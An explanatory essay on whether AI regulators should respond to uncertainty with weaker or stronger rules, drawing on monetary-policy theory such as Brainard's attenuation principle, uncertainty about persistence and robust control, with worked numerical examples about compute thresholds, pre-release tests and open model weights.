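# Should AI regulators act cautiously or aggressively when uncertain about the system they oversee?

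## What does it mean for a regulator to act cautiously or aggressively?

The economic theory of policy under uncertainty deals with how strongly a government body should act when it cannot be sure what its actions will do. Economists have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly with central banks in mind. Some of their results favour a weaker response under uncertainty and others a stronger one. Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and have no settled method for making it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to decide whether to deploy a system when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

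A central bank steers a country's economy by setting interest rates. The US Federal Reserve aims for maximum employment and stable prices, mainly by raising or lowering its target for a single short-term rate, according to its *Monetary Policy*. The San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* estimates that a change takes three months to two years to affect output and one to three years, or more, to affect inflation. An AI regulator faces a similar problem. It sets a requirement, companies it does not control respond, and the effect on risk arrives later and in an amount nobody knew beforehand. But an AI regulator has only a few years' experience of a technology that keeps changing, whereas a central bank can learn from decades of price and employment figures.

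### Two meanings of caution

"Cautious" is a poor word for this subject because different professions use it in nearly opposite senses. To a central banker, a cautious response to uncertainty is a small one. In *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech he gave as Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, Jefferson (2024) traced this idea to the economist William Brainard, who argued in 1967 that policymakers have reason to respond less to shocks when they are unsure how powerful monetary policy is.

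In environmental law, caution can mean a ban. The precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before science has established it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says that a total ban will not always be proportionate, but that in certain cases it is "the sole possible response to a given risk". For example, 46 countries have called for a moratorium or "precautionary pause" on deep-sea mining until scientists fill the gaps in their knowledge of the seabed, according to the IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

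Even within environmental law, the word does not settle how strong the action should be. The same Commission document allows for a research project or a recommendation, and says that sometimes the right response is no binding measure. It also warns against confusing the principle with the caution that scientists apply to their data. The distinction matters because a scientist who is cautious about data hesitates to declare a product dangerous, even when an official who is cautious about public safety would not want it sold.

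Both senses appear in the AI debate, sometimes in the same article. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses "cautious" for the philosophy of commentators who distrust government and oppose restrictions on AI, and "precautionary" for the strict regulation he favours.

Two other terms avoid the confusion. A *restrained response* is an intervention weaker than the one the regulator would choose if it knew the effects for certain, and a *forceful response* is one stronger than that. Because both terms are relative to that choice, even a demanding licensing system is restrained if a fully informed regulator would have banned the technology, and even a modest reporting duty is forceful if that regulator would have left the technology alone.

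### The regulator's problem in symbols

Suppose that society accepts some level of risk from AI. This level need not be zero, and choosing it is, in the European Commission's words, "an eminently political responsibility". Let *y* be the deviation from acceptable risk after the regulator has acted, and *x* the deviation it expects if it makes no new rule. Let *r* be the strictness of the rule, or how demanding it is, and *k* the amount of risk that each unit of strictness removes. Then

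*y* = *x* − *kr*

If *x* = 10 and *k* = 2, a regulator who knows everything sets *r* = 5, because 10 − 2 × 5 = 0. Compared with that benchmark, a rule of strictness 4 is restrained and leaves 2 units of unwanted risk, while a rule of strictness 6 is forceful and pushes risk 2 units below the level society had accepted. The numbers in this and later examples are invented, and the units don't correspond to anything measured.

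Central bank models often have this form. In the simplest model in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* (Martin, 1999), written for the Bank of England, next year's inflation equals *a* times this year's inflation, minus *b* times the interest rate, plus a random shock. Inflation is measured from its target and the interest rate from its neutral level. The first term corresponds to *x*, the inflation the bank expects if it does nothing, and *b* corresponds to *k*. A bank that knows both sets the interest rate to the first term divided by *b*, just as the regulator divides 10 by 2.

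A regulator can miss the benchmark in two directions. If *y* ends up positive, the rule was too weak and failed to prevent some harm. If *y* ends up negative, the rule was too strong, and it caused needless compliance costs and kept products from appearing, in exchange for more protection than society had asked for. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes the same two errors for AI as mistakenly allowing an innovation to spread and mistakenly preventing it.

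The needless burden is the harder of the two to picture, because nobody sees the product that a rule kept off the market. Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, gives an old example in an interview in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). Early motoring rules required a man with a flag to walk in front of the car. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, but an engine is easier to control than a horse. The rule also taught pedestrians to watch the man instead of the car, so they were unprepared once he was gone. This illustrates the burden well, but a car that hits someone does limited damage, so the example is little help in judging technologies whose worst outcome is far larger. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) treats the two sides more evenly, arguing that a regulator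 has to consider both the worst case of releasing a system, which is catastrophic harm, and the worst case of holding it back, which includes the loss of all its benefits.

### What the regulator can do

Regulators can choose among several tools that differ in strictness. The mildest in common use is a reporting duty. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A regulator can go further and require tests before release, or require a licence. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. The strictest tools limit release or training itself. They include moratoriums on certain kinds of AI research, which *Radical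 Optionality* mentions as one possible form of precaution.

Each of these tools can be more or less strict. A licence that every applicant gets within a week may constrain companies less than a reporting duty with heavy fines. The tools also differ in kind. A reporting duty removes little risk by itself, but it gives the regulator some information about *x*. A single number leaves out these differences, and Kaivanto is right to insist that the harm from a mistaken intervention depends on the intervention. Still, a regulator using any of these tools has to decide how strict to be, and *r* stands for that decision.

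### Strength, speed and timing

A regulator chooses separately how strong a rule is, how fast it reaches full strength and when it starts. People call a weak rule, a slow phase-in or a late start cautious. "Restrained" and "forceful" refer only to strength.

The table uses the baseline numbers to show how much the three can differ. It gives the unwanted risk left in each year, assuming that *x* stays at 10 for five years and that a rule works as soon as it is in force.

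| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness 5 at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strictness 4 at once | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Strictness rises by 1 a year to 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Strictness 5, starting in year 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The only restrained rule here, with a strictness of 4, leaves less risk over the period than the full-strength rule that starts late. Regulators may call themselves careful whether they delay a strict law or pass a mild one today, but these are quite different choices.

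Martin draws similar distinctions for interest rates. "Conservatism" means responding less to a given deviation at one point in time, "gradualism" means spreading the response over a longer period, and "caution" means responding less in total. These need not occur together. In one version of Martin's model, when shocks to inflation are permanent, the bank does less at each step but eventually raises rates by the same total amount as a bank that is certain of its policy's effects.

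In the late 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that new technology was letting the economy grow faster without inflation. According to Jefferson, when colleagues were inclined to raise interest rates, Greenspan persuaded them to wait one more meeting and see.

For AI, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators to have the means to act early and to scale that action up or down as conditions change. In the terms used here, that means starting early and keeping the strength adjustable, which is compatible with a restrained first rule. The start date also matters in its own right, according to a 2026 post on Oxford Law Blogs, because the EU has decided to exempt AI systems that companies deploy before its new deadlines. The longer the run-up, the more systems the rules will never cover. A late rule in the table eventually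 has its full effect, but with exemptions like these it would not.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows *x* and *k* and trusts the equation. But it can be uncertain about the outcome in three ways.

*Additive uncertainty* is doubt about outside influences on the outcome, and it does not grow as the rule gets stricter. In symbols, *y* = *x* − *kr* + *e*, where *e* is a disturbance the regulator cannot foresee. Suppose the regulator does not know how many criminal groups will try to misuse AI models next year, and this could raise or lower risk by up to 3 units. The outcome will then be within 3 units of what the regulator aimed for, whether it sets *r* at 1 or at 8.

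*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the size of a known relationship, such as how much risk a rule removes. A regulator may be confident that testing models for help with biological weapons before release makes misuse less likely, but have little idea by how much. Suppose *k*, the amount of risk removed per unit of strictness, could be 1 or 3. A rule of strictness 1 then removes 1 or 3 units of risk, a gap of 2, while a rule of strictness 5 removes 5 or 15, a gap of 10. The stricter rule widens the range of possible outcomes, which is why Brainard argued for a weaker response under this kind of uncertainty.

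The EU's duty to report AI incidents shows how such doubt arises in practice. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. The duty's effect depends on how companies interpret a definition, and a regulator can hardly know that when drafting it. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, consider AI rules generally hard to assess when both the costs and the benefits are so uncertain.

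*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which description of the system is right, often without probabilities for the candidates. For example, a regulator might limit the computing power that developers may use for training. On one description, less training means less dangerous systems, and the baseline equation holds. On another, developers move to countries with less oversight, a danger that *Radical Optionality* raises, and a stricter limit increases the risk. If each unit of strictness added 1 unit of risk, the rule of 5 that should have brought *y* to zero would bring it to 15. On a third, the limit does nothing until it is strict enough to stop a particular capability from appearing, and then it removes most of the risk all at once. More data on *k* will not help a regulator who is using the wrong description.

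Frontier AI seems to involve much of this third kind of doubt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of twenty-two experts, concludes that current methods cannot handle the number of variables involved or their interactions. It also notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but largely leave open how to do them.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

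It also matters whether the regulator can attach probabilities to the possibilities. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, which economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*. Economists usually model additive and parameter uncertainty as risk in Knight's sense. The bank does not know *k*, but it has an average and a spread for it. Martin treats model uncertainty as Knightian. That is often fair, although a regulator who felt able to give each model a probability would be dealing with risk. A policymaker needs probabilities to work out which rule has the best average result.

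Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, makes finer distinctions. With risk, an analyst can say that the chance of death from an activity is 1 in 100,000. With bounded uncertainty, the analyst knows only that the chance of a catastrophe is, say, above 1% and below 10%. With pure Knightian uncertainty, the analyst can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. With ignorance, the analyst cannot even list the outcomes.

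Howell (2024) applies Knight's distinction to AI in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the final text of the EU AI Act, and found "uncertainty" only in the sense of legal uncertainty. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, did not mention uncertainty. Howell objects that both assumed developers can identify and plan for the risks of their products, when developers are still finding out what the products can do. Much of what Howell describes is closer to Sunstein's ignorance than to Knightian uncertainty, since it concerns harms that nobody has thought of. The difference matters because a regulator who can list the possible outcomes can at least prepare for the worst of them.

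Tokson thinks the sceptics overstate how hard AI risk is to estimate. Tokson breaks one path to human extinction through AI into steps: someone builds a system more capable than people, the system's goals diverge from human ones, and the less capable species loses out. Each step has some precedent, Tokson argues, so an analyst can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. If each of the three steps has a probability between 10% and 50%, the product lies between 0.1% and 12.5%. This range bounds the uncertainty, but much less tightly than an insurer's table would.

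*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) recommends rules for specific uses of AI, together with arrangements, including insurance, to compensate for harm that no one could foresee. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers may have several reasons for these requests, including the fear of many claims at once. To set a premium, an insurer also needs roughly the probabilities that Howell says nobody has.

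## Why can doubt about a rule's effect argue for a weaker rule?

Suppose a regulator can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. To compare rules, it must also decide how bad each outcome would be. Economists usually assume a *squared loss*, in which missing the target by *y* in either direction gives a loss of *y*², so a miss of 2 gives a loss of 4 and a miss of 4 gives a loss of 16. The regulator then looks for the strictness with the smallest *expected loss*, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

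### Doubt that makes no difference

The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed in the 1950s that, with squared losses, some kinds of doubt should not change the decision. One kind is additive uncertainty, such as an outside disturbance that adds or subtracts 3 units of risk with equal probability. In the baseline example (*x* = 10, *k* = 2), a regulator that chooses strictness 5 then misses its target by 3 in one direction or the other, for an expected loss of 9. At strictness 4 it ends up at 5 or −1, for an expected loss of (25 + 1)/2 = 13, and strictness 6 also gives 13. The best rule is therefore 5, the same as without the disturbance.

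In general, if *v* is the variance of the disturbance (its average squared distance from its mean), then

expected loss = (*x* − *kr*)² + *v*

The regulator can't affect *v*, so it minimises the first term by setting *r* = *x*/*k*. Economists call this *certainty equivalence* because the policymaker acts as if its best forecast were certain. Martin describes the disturbances as a deadweight loss, which hurts the policymaker without changing its incentives. The Bank of England article *Monetary policy and uncertainty* points out that academic studies often have policymakers act as if they were certain, which makes sense only for one form of uncertainty.

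### Brainard's result

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered doubt about the response to the policy itself. Let each unit of strictness remove *k* units of risk plus an error with mean zero and variance *s*². The outcome is now

*y* = *x* − (*k* + error) × *r* + disturbance

The expected value of a squared quantity equals its mean squared plus its variance. The mean of *y* is *x* − *kr*. Multiplying an error by *r* multiplies its variance by *r*², so if the error and the disturbance are unrelated, the variance of *y* is *r*²*s*² + *v*. Hence

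expected loss = (*x* − *kr*)² + *r*²*s*² + *v*

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *r* to zero:

−2*k*(*x* − *kr*) + 2*rs*² = 0

This rearranges to *r*(*k*² + *s*²) = *kx*, or

*r* = *x*/(*k* + *s*²/*k*)

*Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) gives the formula in this form. It reduces to *x*/*k* when *s*² is zero. A positive *s*² makes the denominator larger and the best rule weaker, which is called the *attenuation principle*. The variance of the outside disturbance, *v*, does not appear in the formula.

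Suppose again that *x* = 10 and that each unit of strictness removes either 1 or 3 units of risk, now with equal probability. The average effect is 2 and its variance is 1, so the best strictness is 10/(2 + ½) = 4. The table leaves out the outside disturbance, which would add the same amount to every row.

| Strictness | *y* if the effect is 1 | *y* if the effect is 3 | Average miss, squared | Variance | Expected loss |
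|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | −8 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

A rule of strictness 5 hits the target on average, but it actually either leaves 5 units too many or removes 5 too many. Lowering the strictness to 4 adds 4 to the loss because the rule now misses the target on average, but subtracts 9 by reducing the variance. Lowering it again to 3 adds another 12 and subtracts only 7, so the regulator should stop at 4. Barlevy attributes this result to the fact that strictness makes the outcome more volatile, while doing nothing adds no volatility. Without that difference, there would be no reason to hold back.

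If the rule turns out to work badly, strictness 4 leaves 6 units of unwanted risk, while strictness 5 would have left 5. The restrained rule's whole advantage comes from the case where the rule works well, because the regulator then overshoots by 2 instead of 5. The restrained rule will not appeal much to someone who cares mainly about the harm that gets through.

How far the regulator should hold back depends on how large the doubt is relative to the effect. With *s*² = 1, it should do 80% of what it would do if it were certain. If *s* is as large as *k* (here *s*² = 4), it should do half, which is 2.5. Even with *s*² = 16, the best strictness is 1. The best strictness never reaches zero while the average effect is positive, and it rises in proportion to the unwanted risk. If that risk were 20 and *s*² were 1, the regulator should go to 8. The formula therefore does not justify passing no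 rule merely because the government is unsure how well the rule would work.

Central banks use larger models, so they cannot simply read off the best policy. For *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia drew many sets of possible parameter values from their estimated distribution and calculated the policy that does best across all the draws. They compared it with a "naive" policy, chosen as if the average values were true. In the example above, a regulator who made the same assumption would choose 5.

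### Several tools, and effects that move with the risk

A regulator that knew the effect of every tool would need only one to hit a single target. Brainard found that a regulator in doubt should generally use them all. Suppose a pre-release test and a security requirement each remove 1 or 3 units of risk per unit of strictness, independently of each other. The best strictness is then about 2.2 for each, and the expected loss falls from 20 with a single rule to about 11. Each rule is weaker than the single rule, but their total strictness is higher (4.4 against 4) because their errors partly cancel.

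Adding a second tool can help even if it is a poor one. If it removes either nothing or 4 units, the regulator should set the first tool at about 3.3 and the second at about 0.8, for an expected loss of about 17. The gain disappears if the two tools succeed and fail together, which could easily happen with AI rules because a test and an incident report may both depend on the same company's honest account of its model.

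Brainard also argued that changes in the economy affect how well policy works by changing the predictability of the response as well as its size. In the example, a tool that is twice as powerful but also twice as unpredictable (*k* = 4, *s* = 2) gives an expected loss of 20, no better than the original. Halving the spread without changing the power cuts the loss to about 6. A regulator may therefore gain more from learning what its existing test does than from adopting a harsher one.

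So far the rule's effect has been unrelated to the outside disturbance. If the two are related, let *c* be their covariance, which is positive when the rule removes most risk at the times when risk turns out high. The best choice becomes

*r* = (*kx* + *c*)/(*k*² + *s*²)

Suppose the disturbance adds or subtracts 6 units, and each unit of strictness removes 3 units when the disturbance adds and 1 when it subtracts. Then *c* = 6 and the best strictness is 5.2, a forceful response even though the regulator is just as unsure of *k* as before. If each unit of strictness instead removes 1 unit when the disturbance adds and 3 when it subtracts, the rule is weakest when it is most needed, and the best strictness drops to 2.8.

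Doubt about a rule's effect can even reverse the direction of the best response. SBI Research's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* (2026), by economists at the State Bank of India, cites Brainard's remark that a policymaker may sometimes do better by going the "wrong" way. If the expected excess were only 2 units in the reverse pattern, the formula would give −0.4, and the regulator should relax an existing rule slightly even though it expects too much risk.

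### How central bankers took up the idea

Central bankers have mostly remembered the simple version. Alan Blinder wrote in 1998 that he had kept the result in mind as Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve. In a passage that Jefferson quotes, Blinder concluded that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, compared the principle to starting with a somewhat smaller dose when a medicine's potency is unknown. He added that the principle does not always hold, as Brainard had made clear, and named cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much.

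In March 2019 a reporter asked Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, why the bank had eased policy at once when many people thought it should wait for the uncertainty to clear. Draghi answered, according to the ECB's transcript, that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps", and went on, "You don't run, but you do move." People who quote the first part as advice to go slowly tend to leave out the second.

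Small first doses and tiny steps are about pace. Brainard's formula describes one decision, so a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to start at 4 or work up to it. Barlevy observes that economists came to treat gradualism and caution as the same thing, and that some cite Brainard as if he had given a general rule for every kind of uncertainty.

The Reserve Bank of India's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, recently set off a dispute over what the principle covers. Conflict in West Asia had raised energy prices, and the bank was waiting to see whether the increase would spread to other prices. In *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges* (2026), a speech at Princeton in April, Malhotra stated the principle accurately and said that it had exceptions. In *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty* (2026), presented at a conference in Zurich in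 May, he listed it again among the ideas that guide central banks.

In response to the April speech, SBI Research argued that caution works for small, temporary shocks but fails for persistent ones, though its economists thought the governor might have meant much the same. After the Zurich speech, BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) argued that markets may read visible caution as tolerance of inflation, and asked whether policymakers could still rely on a principle from another monetary era. Ram's *Is India’s Energy Shock the Same as the Pandemic Shock?* (2026) interpreted the speech as defending India's flexible inflation target more than a single interest-rate decision.

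Most of this dispute is not about Brainard's formula. Malhotra mentioned doubt about how interest rates affect the economy, which is doubt about *k*, but his main reason for waiting was that the energy shock might pass by itself, which is doubt about *x*. That may well be a good reason to wait, since higher interest rates do not increase the supply of oil and can reduce output, but it is not Brainard's reason. AI regulators could also confuse the two kinds of doubt. A government unsure how dangerous the next models will be cannot cite Brainard to justify a weak rule unless it is also unsure what the rule would do.

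### Do the assumptions hold for AI rules?

The derivation rests on five assumptions: a squared loss, known probabilities, a single decision, a known direction of effect, and a status quo whose risk does not depend on the regulator. We can check these assumptions against two possible rules. The first is a compute threshold, which restricts any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Lowering the threshold makes the rule stricter. The second is a pre-release test, which keeps a model off the market if it gives too much help with, for example, biological weapons.

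The squared loss fails for both rules, and most plainly for the test. It treats the delay of a harmless model as equal to the release of a dangerous one whenever the two misses are the same size. Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, advise central bankers to look beyond the most likely outcome when losses are more severe on one side. To see how much this matters, suppose that each squared unit of unwanted risk costs *w* times as much as a squared unit of needless protection. With an effect of 1 or 3, the best strictness is then

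*r* = (30 + 10*w*)/(9 + *w*)

At *w* = 1 this gives Brainard's answer of 4. At *w* = 3 it gives 5, so doubt no longer justifies restraint, and any higher weight calls for a forceful response. A weight of 3 is not extreme for a test that screens for help with biological weapons, though it might be for one that screens for rude answers.

Subjective estimates can meet the assumption of known probabilities, because the formula needs only an average and a variance, and Garga and colleagues accept subjective probabilities for this purpose. An agency could ask specialists how much misuse a test would prevent and use the spread of their answers. For a compute threshold, it would also need to estimate the probabilities of different responses from developers, including finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Garga and colleagues warn against false precision, but the assumption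 holds for a regulator willing to act on judgement. A regulator that is unwilling needs a different criterion, such as minimax, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

The assumption that the regulator decides only once is wrong for both rules, since a government can change a threshold or a pass mark later. In the example with no outside disturbance, a regulator that sets strictness 4 gets an outcome of 6 or −2 and learns at once which effect is true. The following year it can set strictness to 10 or 3⅓ and hit the target exactly. Disturbances make the true effect harder to identify, but a stricter rule makes it easier because the gap between the two outcomes is 2*r*. Brainard's formula does not include this benefit. However, a firm that has shut down a project because of a strict first rule may not restart it when the rule is relaxed.

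The test is reasonably certain to push risk in the right direction, because although a poor test could give false assurance, blocking models that fail it should usually lower the risk. The compute threshold could either lower or raise the risk if developers can move abroad. Suppose a unit of strictness is equally likely to remove 2 units of risk or to add 1. The average effect is 0.5, the variance is 2.25, and the best strictness is 2. Its expected loss is 90, against 100 for no rule and 112.5 for a rule of 5. The formula still works here, but it gives a much weaker rule that is hardly better than no rule. Of the five failures, only this one clearly strengthens the case for restraint.

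In Brainard's model, the regulator can always avoid adding variance by imposing no rule. This holds even when the regulator is unsure how capable the next models will be, as long as that doubt is equally large under every rule. But a pre-release test should remove the most risk in the years when the models are most dangerous, because that is when it stops something. This is the positive covariance described earlier. In the example with *c* = 6, the variance of the outcome is 36 with no rule and 1 at strictness 5, so acting reduces the variance.

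A compute threshold might have its largest effect in a year when scale alone produces a dangerous capability, and its smallest in a year when the danger comes from a method that needs less compute or from abroad. Companies may also take more risks when they expect no rule, in which case *x* depends on what the regulator does. Before using Brainard to justify either rule, an official should therefore ask whether leaving AI companies alone makes the outcome easier to predict.

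## When does doubt argue for a stronger response?

Brainard's case for restraint depends on doubt that grows as a rule gets stricter. Doubt about what happens to the remaining risk favors a stricter rule, because a stricter rule leaves less risk to be uncertain about. Economists have also found that forceful responses are best for policymakers who cannot assign probabilities and therefore guard against the worst case, though this second argument is less general than it first appeared.

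### Doubt about how long a problem lasts

*Persistence* is the share of this year's problem that remains next year if nobody acts. Inflation persists, for example, when workers who have seen prices rise ask for higher wages, which raises prices again. With a persistence of 0.5, half the problem remains after a year, and with a persistence above 1, the problem grows.

Suppose a regulator makes one rule, knows that each unit of strictness removes 2 units of risk, and cares about two years. The unwanted risk in the first year is *x* − 2*r*. In the second year, that remainder is multiplied by a number with mean *a* and variance *v*. The regulator adds up the squared misses of both years, and also counts the burden of the rule itself as 4*r*², the square of the risk it removes. Then

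expected loss = 4*r*² + (*x* − 2*r*)²(1 + *a*² + *v*)

Writing *M* for 1 + *a*² + *v* and setting the derivative to zero gives

*r* = *xM*/(2 + 2*M*)

If *x* = 10 and *a* = 1, doubt about the persistence raises the best strictness from 3.33, when the regulator is sure (*v* = 0), to 3.75, when *v* = 1.

A variance of 1 could mean that the remaining risk is equally likely to vanish or to double. A rule of 3.33 leaves 3.33 units, which become either 0 or 6.67. The average is still 3.33, but the average square is 22, twice what it would be if the risk stayed at 3.33. A rule of 3.75 leaves 2.5 units, which become 0 or 5, and the average square falls to 12.5. The regulator can't reduce the uncertainty, but a stronger rule leaves less risk subject to it.

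Without the burden term, the regulator would choose strictness 5 however unsure it was, because that strictness leaves no unwanted risk to carry over. With the term, the best strictness rises towards 5 as doubt grows (it is 4.55 at *v* = 8) but never passes it. In this version of the model, doubt about persistence can justify a heavier burden to remove unwanted risk, but not pushing risk below the level that society accepts.

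Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, traces the result to Craine (1979), in *Optimal monetary policy with uncertainty*. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found the same for a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is, but found that doubt about the model's other parameters dampens the response. Doubt about persistence strengthens the response only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation, much as the regulator above has to care about burden. If the bank cares only about inflation, this doubt doesn't change its response.

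Craine, however, had only one target and still concluded in favour of a forceful response. Pinkwart traces the disagreement to a seemingly harmless modelling choice. Söderström measures inflation relative to its target and assumes that its persistence is unrelated to the other shocks that move it. Making the same assumption about actual inflation gives a different answer, because the uncertainty about persistence then applies to all of inflation, including the bank's target.

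The same choice arises for AI. Society may tolerate some AI-written fraud today, for instance, but not twice as much. Suppose society accepts 3 units of risk, and both that risk and the unwanted part may vanish or double next year. Even if the regulator ignores the burden of the rule, its best strictness is now 5.5, which takes risk 1 unit below the accepted level.

A real regulator will usually also be unsure how well its rule works. Suppose each unit of strictness removes either 1 or 3 units of risk, with equal probability and independently of the persistence. In the two-year example with the burden term, the best strictness is then 2.86 at *v* = 0 and 3.16 at *v* = 1, both below the 3.33 that a fully informed regulator would choose. The best response is stricter than that only if the variance of the persistence exceeds 2, so a regulator that cites doubt about persistence as a reason for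 a stronger response also has to weigh its doubt about the rule.

### A central bank application

In August 2022, with inflation in the euro area far above target, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank's Executive Board used this argument for raising interest rates forcefully. *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022) names two cases in which Brainard's principle does not hold, which are when interest rates are already near their lowest possible level and when there is uncertainty about how persistent inflation is. Her case did not depend on persistence alone, because she also argued that hesitation would damage the bank's credibility and make inflation costlier to reduce later.

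In the IMF working paper *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) estimate how much higher a central bank would raise rates to insure against persistent inflation. As of early 2023, their baseline had the ECB's policy rate peaking at a quarterly average of 3.7%. Insuring against high persistence would have raised that peak by up to 0.6 percentage points. They advise central banks to presume that inflation is persistent until there is convincing evidence that it isn't. Wrongly presuming persistence makes output fluctuate somewhat more than necessary, but the opposite mistake keeps inflation high for longer and forces the bank to raise rates further and faster.

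These figures come from simulations, so they depend on how harmful the model assumes each mistake to be. Brandao-Marques and colleagues also focus on persistence because they consider it more important than a central bank's other unknowns, such as how strongly interest rates work. Adding doubt about the strength of interest rates would shift the answer back towards restraint, as the example above shows. Even without that doubt, the extra response is modest, at 0.6 points.

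### Which AI risks carry over?

Risks that spread by copying resemble infectious disease more than inflation. *Epidemic Responses Under Uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2020) models a government choosing how much quarantine to impose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Early estimates ranged from 0.08% to 13.04% for the share of cases that ended in death, and from 1.5 to 12 for the number of people each carrier would infect.

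They found that doubt matters more when the government starts with too low an estimate of the disease's severity. In that case, taking its doubt into account raises quarantine almost to the level it would choose if it knew the truth. If it starts with too high an estimate, doubt changes almost nothing. This is because a government that underestimates the disease lets many people become infected, and all of them can infect others if the disease turns out to be worse than expected.

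Barnett and colleagues contrast their result with a remark by Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, who was reluctant to take costly measures without being certain that they would help. Their model covers uncertainty about the disease, so their result counts against the view that an unfamiliar disease calls for a mild response. It doesn't address doubts like de Blasio's about whether the response works. They left uncertainty about the economic costs of quarantine to later work.

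The closest AI case is the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. If a company finds that a model on its own computers is helping criminals, it can remove much of the risk by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, copies remain in circulation, and users can remove safeguards and share altered versions. Nobody knows how persistent that risk is. It could grow as more people learn to use the model, or shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits. Stolen weights raise the same problem, as would a program that could copy itself between computers. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice does not raise this problem if its maker can correct it the next day.

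In the two-year example, a risk that is certain to disappear after a year (*a* = 0, *v* = 0) calls for a strictness of 2.5, while one that is equally likely to vanish or double calls for 3.75, although both start at 10 units. Higher expected persistence accounts for two thirds of the difference, raising strictness to 3.33, and doubt about the persistence accounts for the rest. A regulator therefore has good reason to be stricter about releasing weights than about offering the same model as a service, mostly because the risk lasts and partly because the regulator is unsure how long it will last.

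The argument also assumes that the rule reduces the harm that would otherwise remain. A rule on releasing model weights has to take effect before the release, since no later rule can recall the copies. But it achieves little if a developer in another country releases a similar model a month later.

### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations use a mean and a variance. A regulator that has neither can use minimax, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Economists who apply this idea to central banks call it *robust control*. They borrow their methods from engineers, who want a system to work tolerably even if their description of it is somewhat wrong.

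In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) explains minimax with a puzzle that Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker in a dense forest is one mile from a long straight road but has forgotten which way it lies. She could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around her starting point, which takes up to 7.28 miles. The minimax route, which has the shortest worst case, takes at most 6.40. If every direction is equally likely, some routes that stray outside the circle are shorter on average, but they are much longer if the road lies in the last place she looks.

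The first economists to apply robust control to interest rates mostly found that a central bank should respond more strongly when it doubts its model than when it trusts it. Thomas Sargent (1999) found this for a bank that fears its model's errors will last from one period to the next, and Marc Giannoni (2002) found it for a bank that is unsure of the trade-off between its goals.

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) tested how general this was. It used a two-equation model of the US economy to find the best simple rule linking the interest rate to inflation and output. A bank that trusted the model would raise its rate by 2.71 points for each point of inflation. A bank guarding against both model errors and bad shocks would raise it by 6.42 or 4.80 points, depending on how it measured the worst case. A bank guarding only against model errors would raise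 it by 3.2 points if the errors could be of a very general kind and change over time. If the errors had to stay constant, it would respond to inflation less than the bank that trusted the model.

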